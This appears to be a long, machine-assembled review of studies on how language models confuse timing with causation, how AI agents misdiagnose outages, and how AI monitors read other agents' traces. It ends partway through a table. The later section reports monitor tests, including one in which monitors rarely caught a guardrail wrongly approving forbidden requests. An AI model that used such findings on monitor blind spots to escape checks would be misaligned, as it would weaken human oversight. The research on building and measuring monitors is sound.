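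If both mistakes were false links, the model wrongly blamed 2 of the 14 innocent changes in that run (14%). If both were missed causes, it blamed none of them, but 14 cases are too few to show that false links are rare. A model that wrongly blamed 15% of innocent changes would still have about a one-in-ten chance of getting all 14 right.

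## Do language models infer causes from order alone?

Language models from 2023 and 2024 often treated the order of events, or even the order of words, as evidence of a cause. Reasoning models from 2025 were much better at rejecting unsupported causal claims, but few researchers have tested newer models on order alone.

### Learning from invented events

*LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (Joshi, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023. The researchers invented 100 events with names like "event40", so that the models could not rely on facts from their earlier training, and drew up a hidden map of which events caused which. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 36,000 short passages about these events and checked which causal statements the models assigned the highest probability.

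In one experiment, every training sentence mentioned the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y". The test used pairs in which X caused Y on the hidden causal map. The smallest model chose the correct answer 92.59% of the time when that answer read "X causes Y", and 1.85% of the time when it read "Y is caused by X". These figures match 100 and 2 out of 108 pairs.

The model favored whichever statement kept the two names in the order used in training, even if this reversed cause and effect, so it had not learned which event caused the other. When every training sentence mentioned the later event first, the results switched to 0% and 100%. Larger models also followed the order of the names.

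Ordinary writing may encourage language models to infer causes from order alone. Joshi and colleagues searched a large collection of text for well-known causes and their effects. When the two appeared close together, the cause came first about 61% of the time.

Changing the word order in just 10% of the training sentences greatly weakened the habit. When the researchers made the word order random, the models could learn only from the meaning of words like "before" and "after". The smallest model then correctly ruled out a later event as the cause of an earlier one in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But models of all sizes also made post hoc inferences more often than guessing would, concluding that the earlier event had caused the later one, and the larger models did so more.

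Explicit examples reduced the model's tendency to infer causes from order. The researchers added statements such as "event6 does not cause event8" to some passages, along with statements of real causes. The model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y" for causal pairs that these statements did not cover.

### When the unsupported answer is true

In every pair of events in the post hoc test, X did cause Y on the hidden map, so a model that said so was right. Joshi and colleagues still counted the answer as an error because the order of two events doesn't justify it. This is a fair criticism of the model's reasoning, but the result isn't a false-link rate because the test included no unrelated pairs.

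The remedy has the same problem. After the extra training, the model gave more answers that were false according to the map. It may have learned to be careful about timing or just to answer "no" more often. A test with both causal and unrelated pairs could show which.

The paper also reports results for unrelated pairs, but not for the models trained only on the order of events. A model trained on statements about whether events happened in the same place correctly found no causal relation in 84.5% of these pairs. A model trained on statements about time, place and what would have happened otherwise did so in only 47.5% and claimed a false link in the other 52.5%. Guessing among the three possible answers would have produced false links in 67%.

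These models also had to answer from memory, whereas a monitor usually has the log in its prompt. In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave models stories they could read as they answered. The stories stated each cause explicitly. In one, a charity fundraiser was possible because of a wine tasting, which somebody had organised because of an art exhibition. Human readers worked out the full chain of causes in 98 of 100 stories.

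GPT-4o did well when a story presented events in causal order. When the story began with the final effect and worked backwards, accuracy fell, and it fell further in longer stories. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference. The model did much better when it first wrote out the chain of causes and the researchers took the answers directly from that chain. When they gave the model the story again along with the chain, the improvement disappeared.

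Most of these mistakes were not false links, because the events belonged to one chain. But a monitor could make the same mistakes when reading an incident report that starts with the outage. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) also found that some models did worse when the effect came first, especially if the text only implied the cause.

Yamin and colleagues also found that, in stories built from real sentences, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time when the causes matched its prior expectations and 52% when they did not. A model trained on many accounts of deployments causing outages may therefore attribute an outage to a deployment even when the log shows otherwise.

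### Useless medicines and absurd correlations

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) gave three models the null-contingency task that psychologists use with people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) analysed the results more fully in a paper with the same main title. The researchers wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, in which recovery was equally common with and without a medicine, and asked each model to rate the medicine from 0 to 100.

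In another task from the 2024 paper, the models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. The last column shows how many headlines claimed or suggested a cause.

| Model | Average rating of the medicine | Ratings of 0 | Causal headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76 | None | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% | 28.9% |

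Gemini gave the lowest ratings, but Claude wrote the fewest causal headlines, so a model's score on one of the two tasks is a poor guide to its score on the other.

The ratings probably exaggerate the illusion. The scale was one-sided, and a one-sided scale inflated people's ratings in the experiment by Ng and colleagues. The prompt also described 50 as "quite effective" and told the models to give only a number, so they could not show their working. Carro and colleagues add that models may avoid extreme answers such as 0.

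Some uncertainty was also reasonable. In the example in the 2025 paper, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated patients. The calculation that gave the drug in Barreiro and colleagues' experiment a 23% chance of having some effect gives this medicine a 34% chance. But the effect would be as likely to be harmful as helpful, so that chance can't justify an average rating of 76.

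The order of the patients may have mattered too. The printed list begins with 13 people in a row who took the medicine and recovered. Carro and colleagues suggest testing whether such an opening raises the ratings. An incident log could mislead a monitor in the same way if it began with several failures that followed deployments.

The headlines are harder to interpret. One, which reads like a joke, claimed that clean air in Hilo, Hawaii, was driving people's craving for avocado toast. Carro and colleagues compare the results with an earlier study in which 22% of press releases written by people presented correlations as causes, but those correlations were not deliberately absurd. Warning in the abstract that correlation does not imply causation did not reliably prevent causal headlines. GPT-4o-mini wrote slightly more of them for abstracts with this warning than for abstracts with causal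 wording.

A third task in the 2024 paper directly involved the order of events. The models read a superstition, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and then two people's stories, one in which the bad luck started before the mirror broke and one in which it had a more likely cause. The models then rated how likely bad luck was after someone broke a mirror. GPT-4o-mini's average rating was 57, Claude's was 27 and Gemini's was 14.

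The paper treats any rating above 0 as a sign of the illusion, which is too strict. Bad luck can follow a broken mirror by coincidence, so a model could give a rating above 0 without inferring that the mirror contributed to it.

### Have newer models improved?

Language models have improved most clearly on a test from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Given a list of which variables were correlated and which were independent, models had to decide whether a causal claim must be true. All 17 models tested in the original study did poorly, and most were close to guessing.

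In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) repeated the test with reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The last column below is calculated from their reported scores.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Accepted claims that were valid | Invalid claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (earlier result) | 48% | 21% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 53% | 13% |
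| o3-mini | 63% | 70% | 5% |
| o3-mini, in four stages | 78% | 91% | 1% |

The newer models accepted far fewer unsupported claims, and o3-mini did better still when the researchers split the problem into four prompts. Some of the improvement may come from the instructions, since even the single prompt explained the steps of the PC algorithm, the causal-graph learning method described earlier.

This test doesn't measure how models treat the order of events, however, because its variables have no dates. No one appears to have published a repeat of the null-contingency, headline or mirror tests on the leading models of 2026, so we don't know how far those errors have shrunk, and the 2024 scores are not reliable estimates for current models.

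An example in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) suggests that some newer models are more cautious about inferring causes from order. In the example, Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. The models were asked to judge the claim that the machine would not have beeped if Bob had not pressed the button. The older GPT-4-Turbo accepted the claim. GPT-5.2 answered that it depended, because a timer or something else might have set off the beep.

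The paper counts GPT-4-Turbo's answer as correct, on the grounds that people normally assume there is no other trigger. That may be reasonable for a story about a button, but GPT-5.2's answer would be much better in a system with many possible triggers. A causal reasoning test can therefore penalize a model for the caution that a monitor needs.

The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reports that GPT models tend to see causes where there are none, while Qwen models often refuse to infer a cause even when the text gives enough evidence. It suggests that the GPT models' error may arise because writers rarely mention that two events are unrelated.

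Some recent systems still falsely link events that are close in time. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model uses earlier news to explain price movements on prediction markets. In one case, the price of a bet that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 fell from 0.320 to 0.225 and later recovered. The model gave a responsibility score of 0.75 to an article that said Ethereum was trading flat. It often used the same article to explain price movements in other Ethereum bets, whether they had risen or fallen.

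The article came first and was about the right subject, but it contained no news that could explain a fall. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) found a similar weakness in a test without timing. Models struggled to tell whether one true statement explained another or was merely about a similar subject. A monitor with this weakness could attribute a database failure to a database update because both messages mention the database.

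A model's stated confidence may not reveal such mistakes. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether models could recognise direct causes and found that they stated at least 80% confidence in many of their false claims. The models made more of these confident errors when given worked examples of causal reasoning. Some may not have been real errors, because the test checked answers against a single reference map of causes for each set of variables.

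### What the tests can predict about a monitor

A monitor with tools can count how often failures follow changes and how often they happen without a change, rather than judging from a list of cases. This should remove much of the difficulty in the medicine task, but only if the monitor makes the comparison.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) tested 13 models on this kind of decision. The models had to find which variables directly affected an outcome in a simulated system, with a limited budget for observing the system and running experiments on it. The variables had random names, so the models could not guess from what they already knew.

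The models were better at interpreting good evidence than at collecting it. When the researchers supplied data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, one mid-range model found the right structure in 14 of 15 systems. With the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables change, it found the right structure in 9. In the simpler, linear systems, 94% of the errors the researchers could trace came from the design of the experiments. Making the budget 125 times as large raised the success rate in those systems from 17% to 78%, but the models still ran a properly controlled experiment in only 15% of attempts.

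Many of the possible errors in this test involve mistaking an indirect cause for a direct one, so its error rate does not measure how often models infer false links. The result still suggests a risk that a monitor may look closely at the half-hour before an outage but never check the half-hours after other deployments when no outage occurred. It would then miss evidence that could show the deployment was a coincidence, even if it reasoned well about the rest.

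Tracing a failure back to its causes may also be harder than following events forwards. In *TempoBench* (2025), DeepSeek R1 correctly simulated 96% of the steps in a timed process but scored 32% when it had to identify the causes of an outcome.

These scores don't directly predict how a model would perform on real telemetry (the measurements and logs that a live system produces). If a monitor accepted unrelated pairs as often as o3-mini accepted invalid claims in the correlation test, it would report about two false links a day from the 34 daily chance pairs that 100 alert rules produce. At GPT-4's rate, it would report 11. But real alerts have meaningful names, and the monitor may have information about which components depend on each other. These details can rule out an impossible link or make a false one seem plausible, so the true number could be lower or higher.

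The wording of the question also matters. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out which of two series of alarms caused the other. It compares how well a language model predicts the alarms in each direction and picks the direction with the better predictions. The method assumes that one series caused the other, so it would produce a false link for every unrelated pair. An engineer who asks a monitor "Which deployment caused this outage?" similarly assumes that a deployment was responsible, and a monitor that accepts this will name one even if none was.

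## How often do AI incident investigators blame the wrong event?

AI agents that investigate incidents often name the wrong cause, but published tests seldom show how many of these mistakes come from blaming an event that merely happened around the same time. The test that comes closest has agents diagnose the same faults with and without unrelated disturbances.

### Adding disturbances to a live system

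*SREGym*, by Clark, Su and colleagues, gives AI agents 90 problems in small test versions of online services, such as a shop and a hotel booking site. In each problem, the researchers' software introduces a fault, such as a wrong network port or a failing disk. The agent can run commands on the live system and read its logs, measurements and request records. It submits a diagnosis, then tries to repair the fault.

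Some runs also used noise injection, which adds harmless, unrelated disturbances alongside the real fault. Every five minutes, the software started two random disturbances, each lasting two minutes. A disturbance might restart an unrelated program, delay or drop some network traffic, or put a heavy load on a machine, and the system recovered from it on its own. Claude Code took an average of 314 seconds to reach a diagnosis in the noisy runs, so a typical investigation would have overlapped with about three disturbances.

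The researchers also tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Stratus, a research agent designed for incidents. Each agent attempted every problem three times with noise and three times without.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnoses, no noise | Correct diagnoses, noise | Successful repairs, no noise | Successful repairs, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
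| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 65.2% | 64.0% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 65.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3% | 38.9% | 60.6% | 57.3% |

Noise lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 10 or 11 percentage points in the first three rows. Chance is unlikely to explain three drops of that size, but it could easily explain the 2.4-point drop for Stratus with Kimi K2.5.

Noise had less effect on most of the repairs. If an attempted repair doesn't work, the agent can see that the service is still failing and try something else, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't always prevent a successful repair. Depending on the agent and the noise, between 35% and 59% of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended with a working system.

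Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, as its repairs succeeded 13 points less often with noise. It also gave up sooner with noise, making an average of 1.6 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 3.8 without noise. One possible reason is that the disturbances ended by themselves within two minutes. An agent that tried to repair one would see it disappear and might conclude that the repair had worked, which would be a post hoc inference.

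### How many of the extra errors were false links?

Claude Code got 27% of its diagnoses wrong without added disturbances and 37% wrong with them. This 10-point fall in accuracy does not measure how often it blamed a disturbance. The true figure could be higher than 10% of the noisy runs, because the agent may have blamed a disturbance in some runs that it would have got wrong anyway. It could also be lower, because disturbances can obscure the real fault without the agent blaming them.

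The scoring can also hide false links. A language model judged each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and a diagnosis needed seven favourable answers to pass. One question was whether the diagnosis avoided blaming components unrelated to the fault. A diagnosis that correctly identified the fault but also linked it to an unrelated restart could fail this question and still pass.

Comparing the answers to that one question with and without noise would come much closer to measuring false links than comparing the overall scores. The judge's overall verdicts were fairly reliable, matching a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

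The false-link rate is also a share of unrelated pairs, so it can be lower than the share of investigations that contain a false link. Suppose false links accounted for the whole 10-point fall, with one in each affected run, and each investigation overlapped with three disturbances. Claude Code would then have falsely linked about 3% of the disturbances to the fault, but one report in ten would contain a false link.

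The hardest 13 of the 90 problems involve types of failure that earlier tests did not cover, such as faulty disks and self-sustaining overloads. On these, Claude Code's share of correct diagnoses *rose* from 38% to 51% when noise was added. Codex and Stratus with Kimi K2.5 also improved slightly, while Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did worse.

With noise, Claude Code correctly diagnosed the 13 hard problems in 20 of 39 attempts (three per problem), compared with 15 without it. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that noise helps with hard problems. On the other 77 problems, noise lowered its share of correct diagnoses from 78% to 65%.

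Noise in a real incident may be more misleading than it was in this test. The disturbances did not include deployments or changes to settings, which people usually suspect in an outage, often reasonably. Many of the disturbances also ended within a few minutes, so an agent could have ruled them out by waiting, whereas a new version of a program stays in place. Clark and colleagues add that their largest test service has 40 components, while large companies commonly run thousands.

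### Stopping at the first anomaly

The researchers read the agents' records and found that the agents consistently took the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In one problem, the shop's front page could not contact the shopping cart because a setting was missing. Stratus blamed the product catalogue's unusually low memory limit and raised it. Claude Code blamed the software that records requests. Neither agent inspected the front page's settings in any of its runs.

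Codex solved the same problem by starting from the symptom. It traced the failing cart requests back to the front page and found the missing setting.

Sometimes an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it. In another problem, a program kept crashing because its database had an invalid password. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, even though they had seen that the program could reach the database but not use it, which fits a rejected password much better. In one run, the agent listed the password as a possible cause several times and still blamed a memory shortage.

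Some of these mistakes are not false links between co-timed events. A low memory limit is a permanent feature of the test service, so it did not appear at the same time as the fault. The agents blamed it because it looked odd and they came across it early, much as the repairman in Springfield came across a login from Russia. Clark and colleagues found that agents did this whether the first anomaly was a disturbance or a permanent feature, which suggests that some errors depend more on the order in which the agents searched than on the timing of events.

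The agents also missed real links. Some of the hardest problems combine two conditions that cause a lasting failure only when both are present, such as a limit on memory and a setting that makes programs clear out their memory too often. No agent identified both. In one run, Codex found the resource limit but dismissed the bad setting as a consequence of the failure. A monitor that never connected two events would avoid false links, but it would also miss the causes of failures like these.

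In another run of this kind, an agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed. The agent had made up a cause that fitted the numbers, rather than confusing two real events.

### Explanations that the data do not support

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues examined how often agents make up explanations like this. They used OpenRCA, a collection of 335 recorded failures at a telecoms company, a bank and an online marketplace. Five models investigated each failure, for a total of 1,675 runs. To get full marks, an agent had to name the faulty component, the time the fault began and the reason. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this in 12.5% of cases, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4, in 3.9%.

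The researchers then had another AI agent look for specific errors in the records of each run and checked its classifications themselves. A run could contain several errors.

| Error | Share of runs | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted what the data meant | 71.2% | 67% to 80% |
| Skipped a relevant component or measurement | 63.9% | 54% to 74% |
| Took a symptom for the root cause | 39.9% | 34% to 45% |
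| Examined the wrong period of time | 23.3% | 14% to 34% |
| Did not check a finding against other evidence | 18.6% | 12% to 35% |

The first error, in which the agent gave a coherent explanation that the measurements did not support, comes closest to a false link. But it can also include other mistakes, such as treating a normal reading as high, so 71.2% is not the share of runs with a false link. The third error, stopping at a symptom, is not a false link.

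The fourth error can make unrelated events look co-timed. Kim and colleagues attribute it mainly to confusion over time zones. If an agent reads a failure time of 14:00 in the wrong time zone, it may search a period several hours away from the failure, find only unrelated anomalies, and blame the wrong event even if it reasons carefully about timing.

All five models often made the first two errors, so the researchers concluded that the main problem was the software they all ran in. In this software, one copy of the model decides what to investigate, another writes and runs the code, and the two exchange only written summaries. This design may well contribute, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of weaknesses the models have in common. That would require running the same models in a different design.

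Some of the failures may also have been impossible to diagnose. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* argues that the recorded evidence sometimes gives no good reason to choose the official answer over the alternatives. In one of the bank's cases, the official cause is a heavy processor load on one component, but a second component showed nearly the same pattern, and the first component's delays fell. Traversal sells AI tools for investigating incidents and helped create a rival test, so it has an interest in criticising OpenRCA. If it is right, the low scores partly reflect flaws in the test, although an agent still shouldn't invent an explanation when evidence is missing.

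### Warning the agent in advance

Kim and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by changing the agent's instructions, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the bank's failures. One version described common mistakes, including accepting the first anomaly as the root cause. Another required the agent to write down a possible explanation for each type of measurement, so that it would not, for example, look only at processor use.

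Neither version meaningfully improved the diagnoses. With the first, the agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes. With the second, the agent looked at more types of measurement but misinterpreted what it found about as often as before.

The researchers concluded that better instructions cannot fix the problem, but their evidence for this is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 originally scored 4.4% on the bank's failures, or about three correct answers out of 70. Even if the warnings had doubled that to six, the difference could have been chance. They also picked the lowest-scoring model, and a more capable one might make better use of a warning. The closer reading of the agent's reasoning is more informative because it shows that an agent can repeat a warning without following it.

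Changing what the two copies of the model could see was more promising. When the copy in charge received the actual code and its full output along with the summary, communication errors fell by about 14 or 15 percentage points for two of the four models tested. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose for all four, but only slightly. On 41 of the bank's failures, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one correct diagnosis to three.

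### Unsupported causes in one-fault tests

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* comes closer to counting causal errors. It tested six open-source models, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, on alerts from two test systems. Each model had to name the three most likely root causes and explain how each cause would have produced the alerts. GPT-5 then checked about 3,000 of the investigations for 16 types of error.

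The researchers compared three methods. In the first, the model received all the alerts and a description of the system at once and answered straight away. In the second, it looked up information step by step. In the third, it wrote a plan before looking anything up.

| Error | Answer at once | Step by step | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim without adequate support | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
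| Cause that came after its supposed effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Logical fallacy | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Fixing on one explanation too early | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |

The high figures in the first row apply to whole investigations. GPT-5 flagged an investigation if any of its three explanations contained the error, and the models had to give three even if they would otherwise have given only one. If each explanation had a 35% chance of containing an unsupported claim, independently of the others, 72.5% of investigations would contain at least one such claim. An engineer who read only the first explanation might therefore see far fewer unsupported claims than the table suggests.

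The results may also make planning first look better than it was. The two smallest models failed to complete most of their investigations when they planned first, and an investigation that stops early may contain no causal claim for the judge to criticise. Similarly, the figure for fixing on one explanation was low when models answered at once because the judge counted that error only if the model had had an opportunity to explore.

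None of the rows measures false links between co-timed events. The judge's instructions were to accept plausible speculation consistent with the alerts and the system's structure. Suppose a database and a website that depends on it both raise alerts within a minute of each other, for unrelated reasons. If a model blamed the database for the website's alert, the judge might well accept the claim as plausible. The first row could therefore leave out the most plausible false links.

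The judge's instructions list post hoc inference by name, but only as one of several fallacies in the third row, along with others such as generalising from too few cases. The study counts them all together.

The test also left little room for coincidences. Each case contained a single fault, and the researchers told the models that a fault had caused the alerts. They had removed 3,683 of the 16,205 faults recorded in one of the two systems, or 23%, because these overlapped with the previous fault or began less than 45 seconds after it. This made the remaining cases easier to score, but the overlapping faults would have been a good test of whether models link unrelated failures.

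A few unrelated alerts probably remained, because the software raised an alert whenever a measurement was more than three standard deviations from its average, which can happen without a fault. Removing alerts about requests between services often improved the diagnoses, which suggests that extra information can distract a model. The researchers noticed that these alerts were numerous and noisy, and that the models focused so much on which service had called which that they missed other connections, such as two programs running on the same machine.

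The researchers tested listing the alerts in time order, which might encourage models to infer causes from timing, and grouping them by component. Neither layout was consistently better. Llama 3.2 did better with grouped alerts when it worked step by step, while Command R+ did better with the timeline. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The test measured the accuracy of the diagnoses, so a layout could have changed the kinds of mistakes a model made without changing the number.

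Settling on one explanation too early was among the errors most closely associated with wrong answers. Investigations with this error were at least 45% less likely to be correct. This does not prove that settling early caused the wrong answers, because a confusing case could make a model both stop exploring and answer incorrectly.

### Do newer models reconsider?

The agents in these tests used models from early 2026 or earlier. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes results for two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It uses 120 real bugs from 11 widely used programs that run across many machines. An agent gets a report of the failure and the program's code, and must find the few lines responsible.

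On average, GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of the faulty sections of code, Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%, and GPT-5.4, the model that Codex used in the noise test, found 66.6%. The newer models seem better, but the gap is small compared with the uncertainty from using only 120 bugs.

The newer models still blamed a lot of code that was not at fault. Only 46% of the sections GPT-6 Astra named, and 49% of those Claude Opus 5.5 named, were part of the official answer. Some of the rest may be reasonable alternatives. The researchers examined 20 of GPT-5.4's answers that had missed the official code completely and found that four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different point in the chain of events.

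GPT-6 Astra found faulty code much more often when the report gave clear evidence of where it was. Among reports with no record of where the program had crashed, it found 94.8% of the faulty sections when the report named the faulty function, and 65.6% when the report named neither the function nor the file. An agent that starts from a vague report has to decide which oddities matter, so it has more chances to follow an unrelated one.

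One of the bugs, in ZooKeeper (a program that helps groups of servers coordinate), shows how this happens with real logs. Successful and unsuccessful runs all opened the right log file early. The successful runs searched it for the word "Exception" and found the crucial error. The unsuccessful ones read particular lines or searched for messages about how the servers choose a leader, and found only temporary errors instead.

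Jiang and colleagues describe this as tunnel vision, in which agents settle on an early explanation and rarely recover if it is wrong. To measure it, they checked whether the files an agent finally blamed were among the first two it had opened. The following counts come from the 124 runs they could analyse:

| Where the agent ended up | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| At one of the first two files | 71 | 27 |
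| Somewhere else | 9 | 17 |

Agents rarely moved on from the first two files they opened, and 27 of the 44 unsuccessful runs ended at one of them. But 72% of the runs that ended there were successful, compared with 35% of those that ended elsewhere. An agent staying with its first idea is therefore not enough to show that the idea is wrong. The comparison also doesn't show that moving on is harmful, because agents probably moved on more often when a bug was difficult.

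These counts are also weak evidence about the newest models. At least 103 of the 124 runs used OpenCode, a coding agent that the researchers paired only with the older GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini in their main tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may reconsider more readily, though their results varied substantially between attempts on 14 and 19 of the 120 bugs, respectively.

### When nothing is wrong

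Something was wrong in all the tests so far, so an agent that always named a cause had some chance of being right. *ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, included 1,079 investigations of a simulated online shop. Some were no-fault controls, in which nothing had gone wrong and the right answer was that there was no cause to find. Others contained several faults at once, so an agent also had to avoid attributing every anomaly to one cause.

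The shop has 19 services and produced more than 50 gigabytes of records over six days. Some investigations start within minutes of the failure and others many hours later, by which time many unrelated events may have happened. The opening report ranges from a description of a specific failure to a vague complaint that users are having problems with the site.

At medium difficulty, the best of five leading models found every root cause in 25.3% of incidents. On the hardest cases, which began with a vague report, the best score was 10%. The models often blamed the most visible symptom instead of tracing it to its source. Without the shop's source code, their accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points and they generally invented more causes, perhaps because they could no longer check whether one part of the system could have affected another.

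The weakest model proposed an implausible root cause in about 40% of investigations. An engineer has a good chance of noticing that such an answer is wrong. A false link to a deployment that finished two minutes before the failure would look plausible, so a count of implausible answers could leave it out. The headline scores also combine different kinds of mistakes, and a model could score badly without ever inventing a cause when nothing was wrong.

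The researchers, some of whom work at Traversal, expect models to do even worse in real companies, where systems are larger and much of what people know about them isn't written down. That is plausible, but a company's own agent might have advantages that the models weren't given in the test, such as records of past incidents.

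## What is known about AI monitors that watch other AI systems?

The agents in the previous tests investigated failures in shops, banks and other services. A monitor can also investigate another AI agent. It reads the agent's trace, which is a record of its messages, the tools it used and the results they returned, then decides whether anything went wrong and, if so, where and why.

### A slow tool and a wrong answer

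Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI agent whether it is too late to return a kettle. The trace shows three steps:

| Step | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the returns policy | 1 second | 30 days, or 60 days for kitchen appliances |
| Look up the order | 19 seconds (normally 1) | Kettle, bought 40 days ago |
| Answer the customer | 2 seconds | Too late to return it |

In this trace, the order lookup was very slow, and the agent's answer is wrong because a kettle is a kitchen appliance. The lookup returned the correct date and the agent already had the policy, but it overlooked the exception. Because the delay came just before the answer, a monitor might mistakenly report that the agent gave up waiting and guessed. An engineer could check whether the delay caused the error by rerunning the task with a fast lookup and seeing if the agent still gave the wrong answer.

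Both anomalies were real but unrelated, so a monitor that blamed the delay for the other anomaly would be claiming a false link, not raising a false alarm. A low false-alarm rate doesn't imply a low false-link rate, because a monitor that is good at recognising healthy traces can still be bad at explaining unhealthy ones.

Nobody appears to have published a false-link rate for a monitor of this kind. The published tests measure false alarms or how often a monitor finds the right fault.

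### Recognising injected faults

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) presents AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 traces from five applications. In each application, a team of three to five AI agents does a job such as writing a book or evaluating job candidates. The researchers injected one fault into each of 250 traces and none into the other 25. There were ten types of fault, such as a failed tool, a 15-second delay or a request sent to the wrong agent. Five language models then read each trace and ranked the most likely types of fault, with "no fault" as an option.

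| Model | Clean traces recognised | Correct fault type | Correct type and component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 of 25 | 15.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14 of 25 | 13.6% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 of 25 | 19.2% | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 of 25 | 17.2% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 22 of 25 | 24.8% | 22% |

The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the right fault type in about a quarter of the faulty traces, while guessing would be right about 9% of the time. It also reported a fault in three of the 25 clean traces (12%). The other models' false-alarm rates are less certain because the researchers counted unreadable answers as mistakes. Across the whole test, a third of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were unreadable.

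If only 10 of 1,000 runs had a fault, a monitor with a 12% false-alarm rate would raise about 119 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. But the 12% estimate comes from only 25 clean traces, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

A model can also do well on clean traces by rarely reporting faults. One that always answered "no fault" would get all 25 right. The models usually gave that answer when the researchers had made a guardrail (a check that blocks forbidden requests) approve something it should have stopped. DeepSeek listed this fault among its top three answers in only one of 25 such traces. It listed tool failure, which leaves an explicit error message, in 24 of the 25 traces where a tool had failed.

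"Clean" means only that the researchers injected no faults. The applications ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model that may have made its own mistakes. The ten fault types did not include mistakes in an agent's reasoning.

DeepSeek's first choice of component was wrong in 69% of the traces where the fault had a location. In some of these cases, it may have falsely linked the fault to a harmless irregularity. For example, when the researchers added 15 seconds to a message between agents, that step took anywhere from 3 seconds less to 26 seconds more than in the matching clean run, because the receiving agent's work time varied. So a trace can contain slow steps unrelated to the injected fault. The published scores do not show how often models blamed these steps.

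DeepSeek's answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the test, its first choice of fault changed in 48% of the traces, although its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. An engineer who asked it twice about the same failure might get two different explanations.

In a further experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues gave some of the models a clean run of the same task for comparison. Qwen3-14B then listed the right fault among its top three answers 10.7 percentage points more often overall, and 35 points more often for slow tools. The comparison did not help with the guardrail fault, because the guardrail's verdict was "pass" in both runs. In the kettle example, a clean run would show that 19 seconds is unusual, but not necessarily whether the delay affected the answer.

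### Finding the step that went wrong

Other researchers study failure attribution, the task of identifying which agent caused a run to fail, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collects 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. An algorithm designed most of the teams, and people carefully built the rest.

The researchers looked for the decisive error, which they defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a sensible test of causation, but their formal version also assumes that the agents act correctly after the correction. Taken literally, that version would count an early, harmless mistake as decisive, because the later error that caused the failure would be corrected too. In practice, three experts judged which mistake was mainly responsible, so the labels may avoid this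 problem.

The experts spent 84 hours on the labels and were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of them. They settled these cases by discussion, but some answers counted as wrong may still be defensible. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) likewise describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous.

The main experiments used GPT-4o. It was best at identifying the agent when it read the whole trace at once, and best at identifying the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Its average accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. A newer method, *FALAT* (2026), which searches a trace by following how its steps depend on each other, did much better:

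| | Agent, algorithm-designed teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, algorithm-designed teams | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
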